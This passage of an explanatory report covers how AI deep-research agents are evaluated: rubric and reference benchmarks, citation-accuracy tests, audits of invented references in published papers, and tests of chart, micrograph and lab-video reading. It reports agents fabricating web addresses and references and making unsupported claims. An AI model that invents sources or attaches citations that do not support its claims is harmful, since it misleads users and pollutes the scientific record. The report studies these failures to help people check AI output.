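RACE is also a weak measure of whether a report is true. Yu and colleagues applied it to the two systems in their error analysis. Open Deep Research scored 53.6% and made unsupported claims in 25 of its 100 runs. Step Deep Research scored 48.0%, only 5.6 points lower, but made unsupported claims in 80 of its 100 runs. Du and colleagues check citations with a separate method, FACT.

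RACE approximates expert judgment fairly well. Given two reports on the same task, it preferred the same one as human experts 71.3% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 68.4% of the time. A judge that scored each report directly agreed with the experts 58.9% of the time. Most of the gain came from the reference report and the task-specific criteria. Removing the elaborate weights only lowered agreement to 71.1%. Since experts disagree on nearly a third of pairs, a difference of a point or two doesn't indicate which of two individual reports is better.

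### Scoring against a list of criteria

The main alternative is to write down beforehand what a good report should contain. ResearchRubrics has 101 prompts and 2,593 criteria, all written by people who had strong science backgrounds and knew the areas they worked in, but weren't necessarily specialists. Each criterion has a weight from −5 to +5, and the score is the sum of the weights earned divided by the sum of the positive weights.

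One prompt asks whether social media has done society more good than harm. Three of its criteria award 5 points for covering at least five areas of society, award 3 for mentioning a law or policy response, and deduct 4 for sweeping claims about mental health without citations. A report that meets the first, misses the second and partly meets the third scores (5 + 0 − 2)/8, or 37.5%. If partial verdicts count as zero, the same report scores 5/8, or 62.5%.

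With partial credit, Gemini's agent scored 67.7%, OpenAI's 66.4% and Perplexity's 56.6%. Sharma and colleagues emphasise failures on unstated requirements, such as mentioning side effects when the user only asked how a treatment works. These made up 45 to 49% of the failures in an average task, but also 39% of the criteria, so agents were only somewhat worse at them than at everything else. Failures to combine information from several sources were more disproportionate, making up 25 to 29% of failures but only 16% of the criteria, although the failure share is inflated because it is averaged only over tasks that have such criteria.

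Wang, Ming and colleagues (2025) tried to remove ambiguity from the tasks in *LiveResearchBench*. They asked two deep-research agents which points in each draft question needed clarifying, and experts used the answers to refine the question. The final 100 tasks state the scope, audience and format where these matter. GPT-5 drafted a checklist for each task, and people reviewed it.

The judge uses a checklist to score coverage and presentation, counts errors to score consistency, and compares two reports side by side to score depth of analysis. Wang and colleagues rejected a single mark out of ten because it agreed with people less than 60% of the time. When a report seemed good overall, the judge rarely examined it closely. Du and colleagues' result of 58.9% for direct scoring supports this decision. For the same reason, asking a chatbot about specific points is a better way to check a report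 than asking it for a mark.

*DRACO* bases its 100 tasks on requests that Perplexity users made in September and October 2025 and whose answers they were unhappy with. Twenty-six experts, with help from a language model, wrote an average of 39 criteria for each task, about half of them on factual accuracy. An answer earns at most 20 points for a correct fact but can lose 500 for a dangerous medical recommendation.

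Perplexity's agent, running on Claude Opus 4.6, came first with 70.5%. Claude Opus 4.6 with ordinary web search scored 59.8%, Gemini's agent 59.0% and OpenAI's 52.1%. Perplexity's win on its own test is a reason for suspicion, though two design choices worked against its agent. The tasks came from dissatisfied Perplexity users, and the experts had to revise any task on which the agent scored above 90%. However, the test compared Perplexity's current product with an OpenAI agent from June 2025.

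### Breadth and depth in DRBench Pro

DRBench Pro, from October 2026, measures only how much of a subject a report covers. Huang and colleagues began with 48 Wikipedia articles on subjects such as the temperance movement and the Cray-1 supercomputer. They followed links up to three steps out from each article to build a tree of related facts. In the tree for "roguelike" video games, one chain leads to the game *Rogue*, then to permadeath (a dead character stays dead), then to "save scumming" (restoring a saved file to undo a death). Every link became a criterion. The 144 cases contain 44,102 criteria, about 306 each. The agent sees only a natural-sounding question.

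A program turns the judge's yes-or-no verdicts into two scores, working from the ends of the chains back to the root. For a link with verdict x (1 if the report covers it, 0 if not),

breadth = 0.6x + 0.4b

depth = 0.25x + 0.75d × (0.75 + 0.25x)

where b is the average breadth of the links that follow and d is their depth, with the best-covered link counting twice as much as the next, and so on. For a link at the end of a chain, both scores are x. Suppose that only save scumming follows permadeath. A report that covers permadeath alone gets 0.6 for breadth and 0.25 for depth on this part of the chain. One that covers save scumming alone gets 0.4 and 0.56, and one that covers both gets 1 and 1.

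Each case has ten main branches. Breadth averages them equally, while depth gives seven-eighths of the weight to the best three, so an agent can do well on depth by exploring a few branches thoroughly. Overall coverage is the geometric mean, √(breadth × depth), which falls further below the ordinary average as the two scores move apart. Breadth of 0.8 and depth of 0.4 give 0.57 instead of 0.6, while 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.3 instead of 0.5.

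These are the leading agents that used their own web search, with their scores in per cent:

| Agent | Overall | Breadth | Depth | Average words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 57.04 | 53.09 | 61.91 | 5,273 |
| Grok 4.5 | 50.98 | 49.06 | 53.69 | 1,732 |
| OpenAI o3 Deep Research | 49.45 | 45.77 | 54.32 | 5,298 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 47.80 | 43.13 | 53.96 | 4,447 |
| Perplexity Sonar Deep Research | 46.06 | 40.00 | 54.08 | 8,987 |
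| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 45.50 | 42.65 | 49.44 | 1,523 |

Huang and colleagues ran seven more models in their own framework, which searches only a fixed copy of Wikipedia. Qwen3.8 Max scored 47.9% there and 36.5% with its own web search. Huang and colleagues attribute the gap to differences in how the two set-ups explore a subject. But part of the gap may arise simply because the criteria come from Wikipedia, the only source their framework searches.

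Claude Opus 5 may also have had an advantage because an earlier Claude model built the trees and wrote the questions and criteria. When Huang and colleagues rebuilt ten cases with Kimi K2.6, Claude Opus 5 still came first, but its score fell from 56.8% to 40.2% and its lead over Grok 4.5 shrank from 5.6 points to 2.6.

### How far to trust the scores

Model judges are most reliable on narrow questions. Huang and colleagues' judge agreed with human-reviewed labels on 3,695 yes-or-no verdicts with a macro-F1 of 0.89, which is the average of the F1 scores for the two verdicts. Agreement on ResearchRubrics was 0.72 to 0.76. Deciding whether a report mentions save scumming is easier than deciding whether it draws several studies together. Allowing a third verdict, "partially satisfied", lowered agreement on ResearchRubrics to between 0.53 and 0.57. Adding short examples to the criteria raised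 agreement by one to three points, but when a language model rewrote the criteria in more detail, agreement on yes-or-no verdicts dropped to between 0.51 and 0.56.

The choice of judge model can change a score by more than the gap between competing products. On *DRACO*, Perplexity's leading agent got 70.5% from Gemini-3-Pro, 50.4% from GPT-5.2 and 75.5% from Claude Sonnet 4.5. All three judges ranked the same four systems highest, in the same order. Lower down, OpenAI's o3 agent beat Claude Opus 4.5 by five points with the Gemini judge but lost to it by nine with the Claude judge. The Claude judge scored the two plain Claude systems 10 to 12 points higher than Gemini did, and every other system at most five points higher. That looks like a preference for writing from its own model family, though GPT-5.2 did not clearly favour OpenAI's agents.

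Scores from different benchmarks are even harder to compare. OpenAI's deep-research agent, in versions that may differ slightly, has received all of these:

| Test | Score | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|
| DeepResearch Bench | 47.0% | Quality relative to a reference report, where 50% is a tie |
| ResearchRubrics | 66.4% | Weighted share of human-written criteria |
| LiveResearchBench | 85.0% | Coverage of a checklist drawn from the question |
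| *DRACO* | 52.1% | Weighted share of criteria, half of them on facts |
| DRBench Pro | 49.5% | Breadth and depth across linked Wikipedia facts |

Length also complicates the comparison, since a longer report has more chances to meet a criterion. On ResearchRubrics, systems that wrote longer reports scored higher. Gemini's reports averaged about 7,500 words, OpenAI's 6,300 and Perplexity's 1,800. On DRBench Pro, however, Grok 4.5 came second with reports a fifth as long as Perplexity's, which scored lower. In the test with a 1,200-word target, the gap between the best and worst of the seven models narrowed from 17 points to 11, so length may explain about a third of the differences between them.

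A more basic problem is that a rubric written in advance can only credit what its writers expected. An agent that finds a study from last week overturning the accepted view, or notices that the question rests on a mistake, earns no points for it and may lose some for skipping the standard account. DRBench Pro has the narrowest scoring of this kind. It credits only relations found in Wikipedia and deducts nothing for false statements. Its question on the temperance movement asks for an account "without simply listing every organization or figure involved", yet a report that listed them and explained their connections would probably score very well.

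Full marks would therefore be a strange goal. An o3 report on the origins of roguelikes missed one criterion because it didn't mention that some games build their worlds from preset seed numbers, a detail that a good historian might also leave out. None of the 16 entrants was a human expert, so it is unclear whether a specialist would score close to 57% or far above it.

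## Checking citations and claims

A report can score well on a rubric and still cite a paper that does not exist. Before relying on a report, a user can check five things in order: whether each source exists, whether it supports the sentence that cites it, whether it is good enough evidence, whether the report omits contrary evidence, and whether the conclusion follows. This order saves effort because a source that does not exist needs no further checks. Software does the first check well and the second moderately well, but the other three need someone who knows the field.

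### Does the source exist?

Language models can invent plausible web addresses, so an address that doesn't work may be made up, or it may belong to a real page that has since disappeared. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) used the Wayback Machine, an archive of old copies of web pages, to tell the two apart. A program requested each page and picked out the addresses that failed, not counting those that returned the error code publishers often use to block bots. It classed a failed address as stale if the archive held a copy from any date, and as invented if not.

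They tested ten systems from 2025 on questions from DeepResearch Bench. The table gives six of them, with shares of all the addresses each system cited:

| System | Dead addresses | Invented addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search | 7.8% | 3.0% |
| OpenAI deep research | 10.1% | 3.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 5.9% | 4.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 5.4% | 5.4% |
| GPT-4o with search | 8.8% | 8.8% |
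| Gemini 2.5 Pro deep research | 18.5% | 13.3% |

Rao and colleagues conclude that deep-research agents invent a larger share of the web addresses they give than models with ordinary search do (10.7% against 4.8%). However, Gemini's agent supplied almost three-quarters of the agents' addresses, so the result mostly reflects that one agent. OpenAI's agent did better than six of the eight search models. The method also counts a real page as invented if the web archive used for checking never copied it.

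To compare fields, the researchers gave three other models expert questions from 32 fields. The share of dead addresses ranged from 5.4% in business to 11.4% in theology. Claude Sonnet 4.5's share varied most, from 4.0% in mathematics to 17.4% in healthcare. These figures include pages that once existed but have since gone offline, so they don't show that models invent more sources in theology.

Rao and colleagues then gave the three models a tool called urlhealth, which runs the same test as they work so that they can replace addresses that fail. On 435 questions, dead addresses in the final answers fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. But the tool couldn't classify another 10 to 20% of addresses, often because of paywalls or sites that block bots. When the researchers opened a sample of 600 of these in a real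 browser, 11% were dead, so the true share of dead addresses in the final answers is probably between 1% and 3%. The model also has to act on the results. GPT-5-nano kept proposing addresses that the tool had already rejected, in one case over 14 rounds.

References to papers are harder to check than web addresses because databases are incomplete and a preprint may differ from its published version. Tong, Nie and Zhang (2026), in *CiteAnchor*, used GPT-5.6 Luna to detect invented references with an F1 of 0.84. Their program correctly handled about 75% of 423 invented references from real documents, which included identifying the genuine source where there was one. Comparing several models also helps. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) audited 69,557 references from ten models and found that keeping only references that three or more models agreed on raised the share of real ones from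 16.5% to 95.6%. However, this filter probably favours famous papers.

### Invented references in published papers

Careful authors can miss an invented reference. Maxim Topaz, who studies medical AI at Columbia University, told the journalist Lin Zichen (2026, *AI催生生物医学科研危机？*) that a chatbot had added one to a commentary while polishing the text. Topaz had checked the citations before submitting it, but the journal's editor found the error. In another case, reported by Naddaf and Quill (2026) in *The growing problem of hallucinated citations*, a dental journal cited a paper under the name of Guillaume Cabanac, a computer scientist who looks for fabricated papers. Cabanac did not recognise the paper.

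Topaz later led an audit of about 2.5 million biomedical papers for *The Lancet*. The share with at least one invented reference rose from 1 in 2,828 in 2023 to 1 in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026, according to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026). Most of these papers had only one or two invented references, but in one paper 18 of 30 appeared to be invented. In a separate case, a librarian found that 12 of the 14 references in a Springer Nature article on bowel surgery did not exist.

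Estimates of the number of invented references differ enormously. The *Lancet* audit found 4,046, according to Eye on Optics' *Fake citations abound in medical literature* (2026). In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) estimate that PubMed Central, which the audit also used, gained 8,140 in August 2025 alone, twice what the audit found in three years. They matched 111 million references from four archives against databases and attributed the rise in unmatched titles since late 2022 to language models. The audit's count is a minimum because it left out references without PubMed identifiers, as Practical Neurology notes, and an invented paper is unlikely to have one. The larger estimate could be too high if authors have also begun citing more real sources that the databases don't list.

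Zhao and colleagues put the rate in August 2025 at 0.2 to 0.4% of references in three of the archives and 1.9% in SSRN, which holds social-science preprints. Screening misses most of them, with an estimated 78.8% getting past arXiv's moderators. In a sample of biology preprints, 85.3% of them were still there in the journal version.

Invented references are also increasing in conference papers. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) found them in nearly 300 papers from three language-technology conferences in 2024 and 2025. Half of those papers were from the most recent meeting. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) counted 3 invented references at a computing-education symposium in 2025 and 17 in 2026.

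Invented references may be becoming less common. On 28 November 2026, Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* carried the headline "Hallucinated references may be a thing of the past", and none of these audits covers papers published after early 2026. But the invented references already in print remain, so a paper cited in a published bibliography may not exist. A user should look for the paper itself on the publisher's site or in a database.

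### Does the source support the sentence?

Mohammad Hosseini, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, told Retraction Watch that inaccurate or biased citations are a bigger problem than wholly invented ones. They are also harder to detect, because a person or a program has to read the source.

Du and colleagues automate this reading with FACT, the citation test in DeepResearch Bench. A model judge extracts each statement in a report and the address it cites as a pair, then merges pairs that state the same fact from the same page. A program fetches the text of the page, and the judge decides whether the text supports the statement. Citation accuracy is the share of pairs that pass. FACT also reports effective citations, the average number of passing pairs per task.

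In the 2025 results, citation accuracy for deep-research agents ranged from 78.0% for OpenAI's to 90.2% for Perplexity's. Models with ordinary search ranged from 39.4% for one of Perplexity's models to 94.0% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. High accuracy can reflect cautious citing. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged about ten supported citations and less than one unsupported citation per answer. Gemini's agent, at 81.4% accuracy, averaged 111 supported citations, which implies about 25 unsupported ones per report.

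Rao and colleagues object that FACT assumes the cited pages can be opened. If FACT doesn't count dead pages, Gemini's 81.4% citation accuracy applies only to the 81.5% of its links that work, and about 66% of all its citations would be accurate.

Later models do no better on a stricter test. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer et al., 2026) tested 14 models on 130 research questions. For the leading commercial models, over 94% of links worked and over 80% led to a page on the right topic, but the share of cited claims that passed a fact check ranged from only 39% for GPT-5 Mini to 77% for Claude Opus 4.5. These scores are lower than FACT's partly because the test applies a citation at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it, and fails a claim if the judge is uncertain.

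More searching made the citations worse. When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of claims that passed fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers suggest that the models mix up facts when combining too many sources. This result and OpenAI's finding that more browsing helps can both be true, because a model may find the right answer through a long search and still cite the wrong page for it.

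*DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) also looked for citations that a report should have included. It used two grids for each answer, with a row for every statement and a column for every source. The first grid marks the sources each statement cites, and the second marks the sources that support it. In the paper's example, the first grid has seven marks, the second has ten, and four marks appear in both. Citation accuracy is the share of citations that support their statement, here 4/7, or 57%. Citation thoroughness is the share of supporting sources that were cited, here 4/10. If a statement's row in the second grid is empty, none of the listed sources supports it.

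In an August 2025 audit, GPT-5's deep-research mode had the best results, with 79.1% citation accuracy and 12.5% of relevant statements unsupported. The unsupported share was 53.6% for Gemini's agent, 90.2% for Copilot's and 97.5% for Perplexity's. Perplexity's figure is hard to reconcile with its 58.0% citation accuracy, because a statement with an accurate citation has a source that supports it. The audit also used a model as a judge, and its verdicts correlated only moderately with those of people (0.62 on 100 checks). A judge like this is useful for choosing which citations to read first, but not as a substitute for reading them.

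### Where the unsupported sentences come from

In a system with several agents, a claim passes from web page to summary to notes to report, and it can lose its meaning or its citation at each step. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) traced these losses in three open-source systems on 20 DeepResearch Bench tasks. It compared each agent's sentences with the material that agent had received, not with the original web pages. A model judge looked for passages in that material that supported each sentence. If it found no support or only partial support, the sentence counted as at least partly made up. If the supporting passages had no citations, the sentence counted as relying on unsourced material. The judge then checked whether the sentence had its own citations and whether they covered everything it drew on.

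These are the shares of sentences in which each agent introduced a mistake:

| Agent's job | AI-Q (Nvidia) | MS-Agent | TrajectoryKit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying passages from a page | 3.8% | 6.4% | – |
| Summarising what a search found | 62.0% | 0.9% | 14.9% |
| Writing research notes | 70.8% | 46.6% | 50.0% |
| Writing a chapter | – | 61.6% | – |
| Coordinating and finishing the report | 30.9% | 16.8% | 92.5% |

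Agents that handled one page at a time made few mistakes. MS-Agent's summariser processed each page separately, while AI-Q's combined all the pages from a search. This probably explains much of the gap between their error rates, which were 0.9% for MS-Agent and 62.0% for AI-Q.

Hirsch and colleagues traced errors in the finished reports by taking each sentence that needed a citation but lacked adequate support and working backwards from the coordinator until they found an agent that had made a mistake. The coordinator was responsible for 84.7% of these errors in AI-Q, 52.6% in MS-Agent and 100% in TrajectoryKit. The AI-Q figures understate the note-writers' mistakes because the trace stops at the first mistake found, so a sentence that went wrong in the notes and again in the report counts only against the coordinator.

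About 31% of the errors in AI-Q's reports were invented content. The rest were citation errors, in which the claim matched the coordinator's or note-writer's material but the citation was missing or incomplete. In TrajectoryKit's reports, 95% of the errors were invented content. TrajectoryKit uses a small model throughout, and a common error was attributing a precise statistic to a real source that didn't contain it, so exact figures are a good place to start checking. The judge chose the same error label as people for 76% of 50 sentences, so small differences between these percentages mean little.

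Only 58.7% of the sentences that needed a citation in AI-Q's reports had one that supported them, compared with 28.5% for MS-Agent and 7.1% for TrajectoryKit. Hirsch and colleagues tested two changes to AI-Q on 50 tasks. One gave the coordinator passages copied from the sources instead of notes, and the other told it not to use uncited information. Each raised the share of supported sentences from about 64.5% to 70%, but the standard errors were three to four points, so some of the gain could be chance. Both changes left the RACE score almost the same.

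In the same test, 87.6% of the unmodified system's citations were relevant to their sentences. A user who only follows links would find most of the citations relevant but miss the sentences that have no adequate citation.

### How much a spot check misses

Suppose a report has 60 citations, of which 5% point to nothing, and 90% of the rest support their sentences. Three citations lead nowhere. Of the other 57, about 51 are sound (57 × 0.9 = 51.3), so about nine of the 60 are bad. If a user checks five at random, the chance that all five are sound is

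(51/60) × (50/59) × (49/58) × (48/57) × (47/56) = 0.43

The user thus has a 43% chance of finding no problem and a 77% chance of missing all three citations that lead nowhere. Even a report with 26 bad citations out of 60 would pass this spot check about one time in twenty. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the nine bad ones, the user would have to check 16 citations, and would probably still miss most of the bad ones.

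It is better to check all 60 web addresses with software and read only the sources cited for the most important claims. Picking sources to read at random would still be risky, because even with the three dead links removed, a sample of five from the remaining 57 citations would miss all six unsupported ones 56% of the time.

### Judging the evidence and the conclusion

A citation can be real and accurate but still be weak evidence. The citation criteria in *DRACO* partly address this by rewarding reports that cite primary sources, such as a company's own filing instead of a news story about it. Perplexity's agent with Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest on these criteria, at 64.6%, and agents and models from other companies scored between 42% and 56%. The same agent scored 90.3% for presentation, so a polished report may still have poor sources.

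*BizSage* (2026), an audit of business-research systems, found that about 40% of one system's valid citations came from unrelated fields. A test for invented references would pass all of these. According to the survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), no benchmark yet covers the whole chain from a claim to its citation, the cited passage and the reliability of the source.

An expert has to ask whether a study was large enough, whether it measured the right thing and whether it applies to the case at hand. Software can help by looking up retractions, but the lack of a retraction is only weak evidence that a paper is sound. At the time of the *Lancet* audit, publishers had taken no action on over 98% of the papers with invented references.

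Checking a report's citations doesn't reveal evidence the report left out. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues tested for one-sided answers with 168 debate questions, such as why alternative energy cannot effectively replace fossil fuels. They counted an answer as one-sided if it gave no statements for one of the two positions. GPT-5's deep-research mode gave one-sided answers to 54.7% of the questions and Copilot's agent to 94.8%. The wording of the questions invites a one-sided answer, but users often ask leading questions without noticing. A simple remedy is to start a new session, ask the opposite question and compare the sources. If both reports draw on the same narrow set of papers, an expert may still know of an objection that neither search found.

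The last check is whether the conclusion still holds without the citations that failed. Journals face a similar question when deciding whether to retract a paper. Two former editors of medical journals, Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, argue that journals should retract any paper with an invented reference. David Resnik of the US National Institutes of Health told Retraction Watch that retraction should depend on how much the results rely on the citation. Resnik's test is more useful for someone reading an AI report, although an invented source is also a reason to read the rest more carefully.

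A conclusion can be unsupported even when every citation is accurate. Suppose a report on drinking water cites five good studies in which treatment plants removed 95% of microplastics, and concludes that treated water is nearly free of them. If all five studies counted only particles larger than 100 micrometres, the conclusion doesn't follow, because smaller particles may remain. A program that checks one sentence against one source could approve every cited sentence and miss this error, which a water engineer would probably notice at once.

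## Reading figures, tables and laboratory video

Many results appear in a paper only as a curve or an image, so an assistant has to read the figure to use them, and a program that checks citations against a page's text cannot confirm them. By late 2026 the best models read simple charts well, but they still got more than a quarter of the questions wrong on a test of specialised professional charts.

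### From image to answer

A multimodal assistant usually shrinks a large image and cuts it into a grid of square patches. With patches 28 pixels wide, a figure of 1,120 by 840 pixels becomes 40 × 30 = 1,200 patches. A neural network called a vision encoder turns each patch into a list of numbers, in the same form as the lists that represent words. The language model then receives the patches, the caption and the user's question as one sequence.

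Image processing loses some detail. Shrinking a scanned page from 2,480 pixels wide to 1,120 reduces a line two pixels thick to less than one. Even in a sharp image, a single patch can contain pieces of three curves, which the encoder has to summarise together.

Newer assistants can go back to the original image and enlarge one region, so that it gets more patches, or write code that finds every pixel of a given colour. Enlarging only helps if the assistant chooses the right region. *Section 6*, an online summary of tests on Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, lists both a cropping tool and Python image libraries.

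The caption usually reaches the model as text, while the curves reach it only as patches, so a model can understand what a plot is about and still misread it. Consider a logarithmic axis with the mark for 10 at pixel row 400 and the mark for 1,000 at row 200. A curve crosses row 330, which is 35% of the way up. The exponent rises from 1 to 3 between the marks, so

log₁₀(value) = 1 + 0.35 × (3 − 1) = 1.7

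and the value is about 50. A model that treats the axis as linear gets 10 + 0.35 × 990, or about 357, which is seven times too high. Even with the right formula, an error of five pixels changes the answer by about 12%.

To use a legend, the model has to match a short coloured sample to a thin line elsewhere in the figure, and the lines may cross or have similar shades. Panels can also have different scales, so a taller bar in one panel may represent a smaller number than a shorter bar in another.

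*ChartMuseum* (2025) tested this weakness with 1,162 questions about charts from 184 sources. People answered 93% correctly, while the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, answered 63% correctly. On a separate set of artificial charts that required purely visual comparison, the models' accuracy fell as the charts got more crowded, while people's accuracy stayed high. Surge AI, a data company, reports that several models now score above 80% on the main test.

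### Reading values from professional charts

Surge AI built a harder benchmark, Chartography, in 2026. Clinicians, engineers and other professionals wrote questions about the charts they use at work, such as survival curves, contour maps and wind roses. They also set an acceptable range for each answer, based on how precisely a person can read that chart. For the median height of a four-year-old girl on a growth chart, the answer is 100.5 cm and the range is 100 to 101 cm. For a question about a contour map of wind speeds, any answer from 140 to 150 mph is correct.

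The best model at launch, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 45%. Scores rose quickly after that. These are the results listed in November 2026 on Surge AI's *DAYJOB* page, which has the company's leaderboards, and on Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page, where the models had no tools:

| Model | Surge AI's figure | Anthropic's figure |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 45.0% | – |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 46.2% | 44.8% |
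| GPT-6 Sol | 53.6% | – |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 66.3% | 64.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 71.0% | 71.0% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 71.6% | – |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | – | 72.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | – | 73.4% |

The two sources' scores for the same model differ by up to two points, so the order of the top four means little. Surge AI gives no human score for comparison. A biologist may get worse results than the table suggests, because Fable 5.2's safeguards pass many biology questions to less capable Opus models.

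Surge AI's account of the errors dates from the launch, so newer models may make fewer of them, but it still suggests what users can look for. Models often picked the right curve but read a peak two gridlines too low, or confused one axis label with its neighbour. On a Sankey diagram, which shows flows as bands of varying width, every model found the largest flow into a sector but missed the three thinner ones beside it. Longer reasoning often didn't help because the model kept building on its first misreading. The written explanation can be persuasive because only one number in it is wrong.

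Some errors came from not knowing a convention. In one question, models had to work out how wide a bed of protective stones should be at the end of a drainage pipe, for a flow smaller than any on the chart. Engineers use the lowest plotted value in that case, but most models extended the curve beyond the chart.

A model may also get the right answer without using the figure. *MaterialFigBENCH* (2026), a set of university-level materials science problems, found that models often relied on memorized facts about a material. They had improved modestly on some figures, such as Arrhenius plots (the logarithm of a rate against inverse temperature), but were still weak at precise measurement. Relying on memorized values is particularly risky in research, where a figure may be interesting because it differs from the textbook. A quick test is to ask the same question in a new session without the figure.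 If the assistant confidently gives the same number, it may not have used the figure.

### Redrawing the plot

The best way to check the values an assistant has read from a plot is to redraw the plot from them. The assistant should return a table with one row per point, giving the series and both coordinates, along with the axis marks it used to convert positions into values. The user can then plot the table in ordinary software and lay the result over the original, which makes swapped series, missing lines and shifted peaks easy to see.

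The new plot must have the same type of axis and the same limits as the original. In the earlier example, the mistaken value of 357 would appear 78% of the way up a logarithmic axis instead of 35%. If the assistant also redraws the axis as linear, 357 appears 35% of the way up, and the two curves match there even though the value is wrong. Comparing the tick labels before the curves would reveal the changed axis.

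Redrawing doesn't catch a misunderstood convention, such as the rule about the drainage pipe. It also takes longer than downloading the data, so the user should first look for the original numbers in the paper's supplement or a repository. If they are missing, the error from reading the figure carries over into later statistical analysis.

*A Pathway to General-Purpose Scientific AI* (2026) describes a competition that tested this kind of extraction on 1,951 figures from 205 papers about atomic layer deposition and etching, which add or remove material in extremely thin layers. Experts annotated the figures so that entrants could be scored on the data tables they recovered, their summaries and their answers to questions.

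### Figures inside a paper

Researchers often ask about a finding without saying which figure contains it. *LABBench2* (Laurent, Bou and colleagues, 2026) separates the steps involved in answering such a question. Biologists wrote 101 questions about figures and 100 about tables, each answerable only from that figure or table. A model received the image, the whole paper as a PDF, or only the question, in which case it also had to find the paper.

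Models such as Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro did well when they were given the image, especially with tables, where most of the information is printed text. Accuracy fell at each step, and it fell most when the models had to find the right paper and then the right figure in it. Web search and code helped them find papers, but they still had trouble getting information out of the figures. Results were worse for supplementary files than for the main text, perhaps because supplements come in so many formats.

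A user can avoid two of the three steps by pasting in the figure, preferably at full resolution and with its caption. If the user instead uploads a 40-page PDF and asks about "the survival data", the assistant may choose the wrong figure.

LABBench2's questions are open-ended, which makes them harder than those in its predecessor, LAB-Bench, where models could pick from a list of answers. Models scored 26 to 46 percentage points lower on LABBench2 across the task types the two benchmarks share. Claude Mythos Preview reached 79.7% on LAB-Bench's figure questions without tools in April 2026, according to *Section 6*, so those questions can now do little to distinguish the leading models.

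Scores on CharXiv, a set of 2,323 charts from preprints, have followed a similar course. When it appeared in 2024, people answered 80.5% of its reasoning questions correctly and GPT-4o 47.1%. On the leaderboard at Mercor, a company that builds AI evaluations, four models now score between 92% and 95% on the public version but only about 83% on Mercor's extended version. The models may have seen some of the public questions in training, or the added questions may be harder. Either way, scores above 90% on the public questions overstate how well a model will read a new chart.

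Whole documents remain much harder than single charts. GPT-6 Astra scored 71.0% on Chartography but 34.2% on GDP.pdf, Surge AI's test of questions about professional PDFs, where the best score was 35%. The two tests differ in more than length, so the gap doesn't show how much the extra pages alone lower scores, but it is consistent with the pattern in LABBench2.

### Micrographs, spectra and chemical structures

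A micrograph is raw data from an instrument and, unlike a plot drawn for readers, has no legend to distinguish a nucleus from dirt. *Probing Scientific General Intelligence of LLMs with Scientist-Aligned Workflows* (2025) treats such "observation images" as a separate category from charts, photographs of experiments, simulations and diagrams of processes.

The evidence here is older and thinner than for charts. *MicroVQA* (2025), by Burgess and colleagues, tested models on 1,042 multiple-choice questions that biologists wrote about microscope images. Some questions required proposing a hypothesis or an experiment. The best model scored 53%. Experts who examined the models' reasoning found that errors of perception were the most common kind, ahead of gaps in knowledge. In *MaCBench* (2025), which covers chemistry and materials science, Alampara and colleagues found that models were nearly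 perfect at recognising laboratory equipment but had trouble with spatial relationships and with combining information from an image and a text.

Both studies tested models that have since been replaced several times, so 53% is a poor guide to what a current model can do. However, the newer *LabOPBench* (October 2026) still found that all eight models it tested had substantial limitations in deciding what evidence means for a particular experiment. Experts in organic synthesis and materials science wrote its 756 questions around real laboratory materials.

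Agents can answer a narrow question about a spectrum more easily than they can identify an unknown compound, which requires choosing among many structures, several of which may explain the same peaks. In Aspuru-Guzik's search for the best oxidant for a dye, the agent had a specific molecule to look for, and chemists confirmed its readings of the mass spectra. For an unknown compound, a chemist can ask the agent to list the peak positions, the part of the molecule that supposedly causes each peak, and any peaks left unexplained. The chemist can then quickly compare the positions with the instrument's own peak list.

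The original micrograph file is a better input than a screenshot, which may lose the scale and the true brightness values. If two panels have different contrast settings, a brighter spot does not necessarily mean more protein, even if an assistant says it does.

### Following a procedure on video

A video model works on a series of still frames, so it has to read each frame and track what changes between frames. To tell whether a scientist has already added a reagent, it may have to detect a half-second movement from several minutes earlier.

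LabOS, a Stanford and Princeton system that watches bench work through smart glasses, began with a test of whether existing models could do this. Seven researchers recorded more than 200 sessions, mostly two to ten minutes long, each with a reference protocol (Cong, Smerkous and colleagues, 2025, *LabOS*). Five experts marked when every step started and stopped, and labelled errors such as a breach of sterile technique or a wrong incubation time.

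The models had to write out the procedure they saw or identify what had gone wrong, and human experts scored their answers from 0 to 5. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best at describing the procedure, with 2.86. Leading models, including GPT-4o, scored only about 2 on finding errors. Models can apparently recognise a step, such as pipetting, but miss a mistake in it, such as the tip touching the bench.

In *LabRobFail* (July 2026), general models had similar trouble with videos of laboratory robots. GPT-5.4 was right 52% of the time about whether a failure had occurred, and found the moment of failure in 16% of cases. If half the videos contained a failure, guessing would do almost as well on the first task. A model trained specifically on such videos scored 91% and 77% on the two tasks, but it was tested in settings it had also seen during training.

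### LabOS at the bench

Cong and colleagues also built a specialised model, by training Qwen-VL, an open model, on laboratory videos paired with expert descriptions. They then used reinforcement learning to reward accurate steps, safe practice and a suitable level of detail. The largest version detected errors with over 90% accuracy on videos held back from training, and did better than GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

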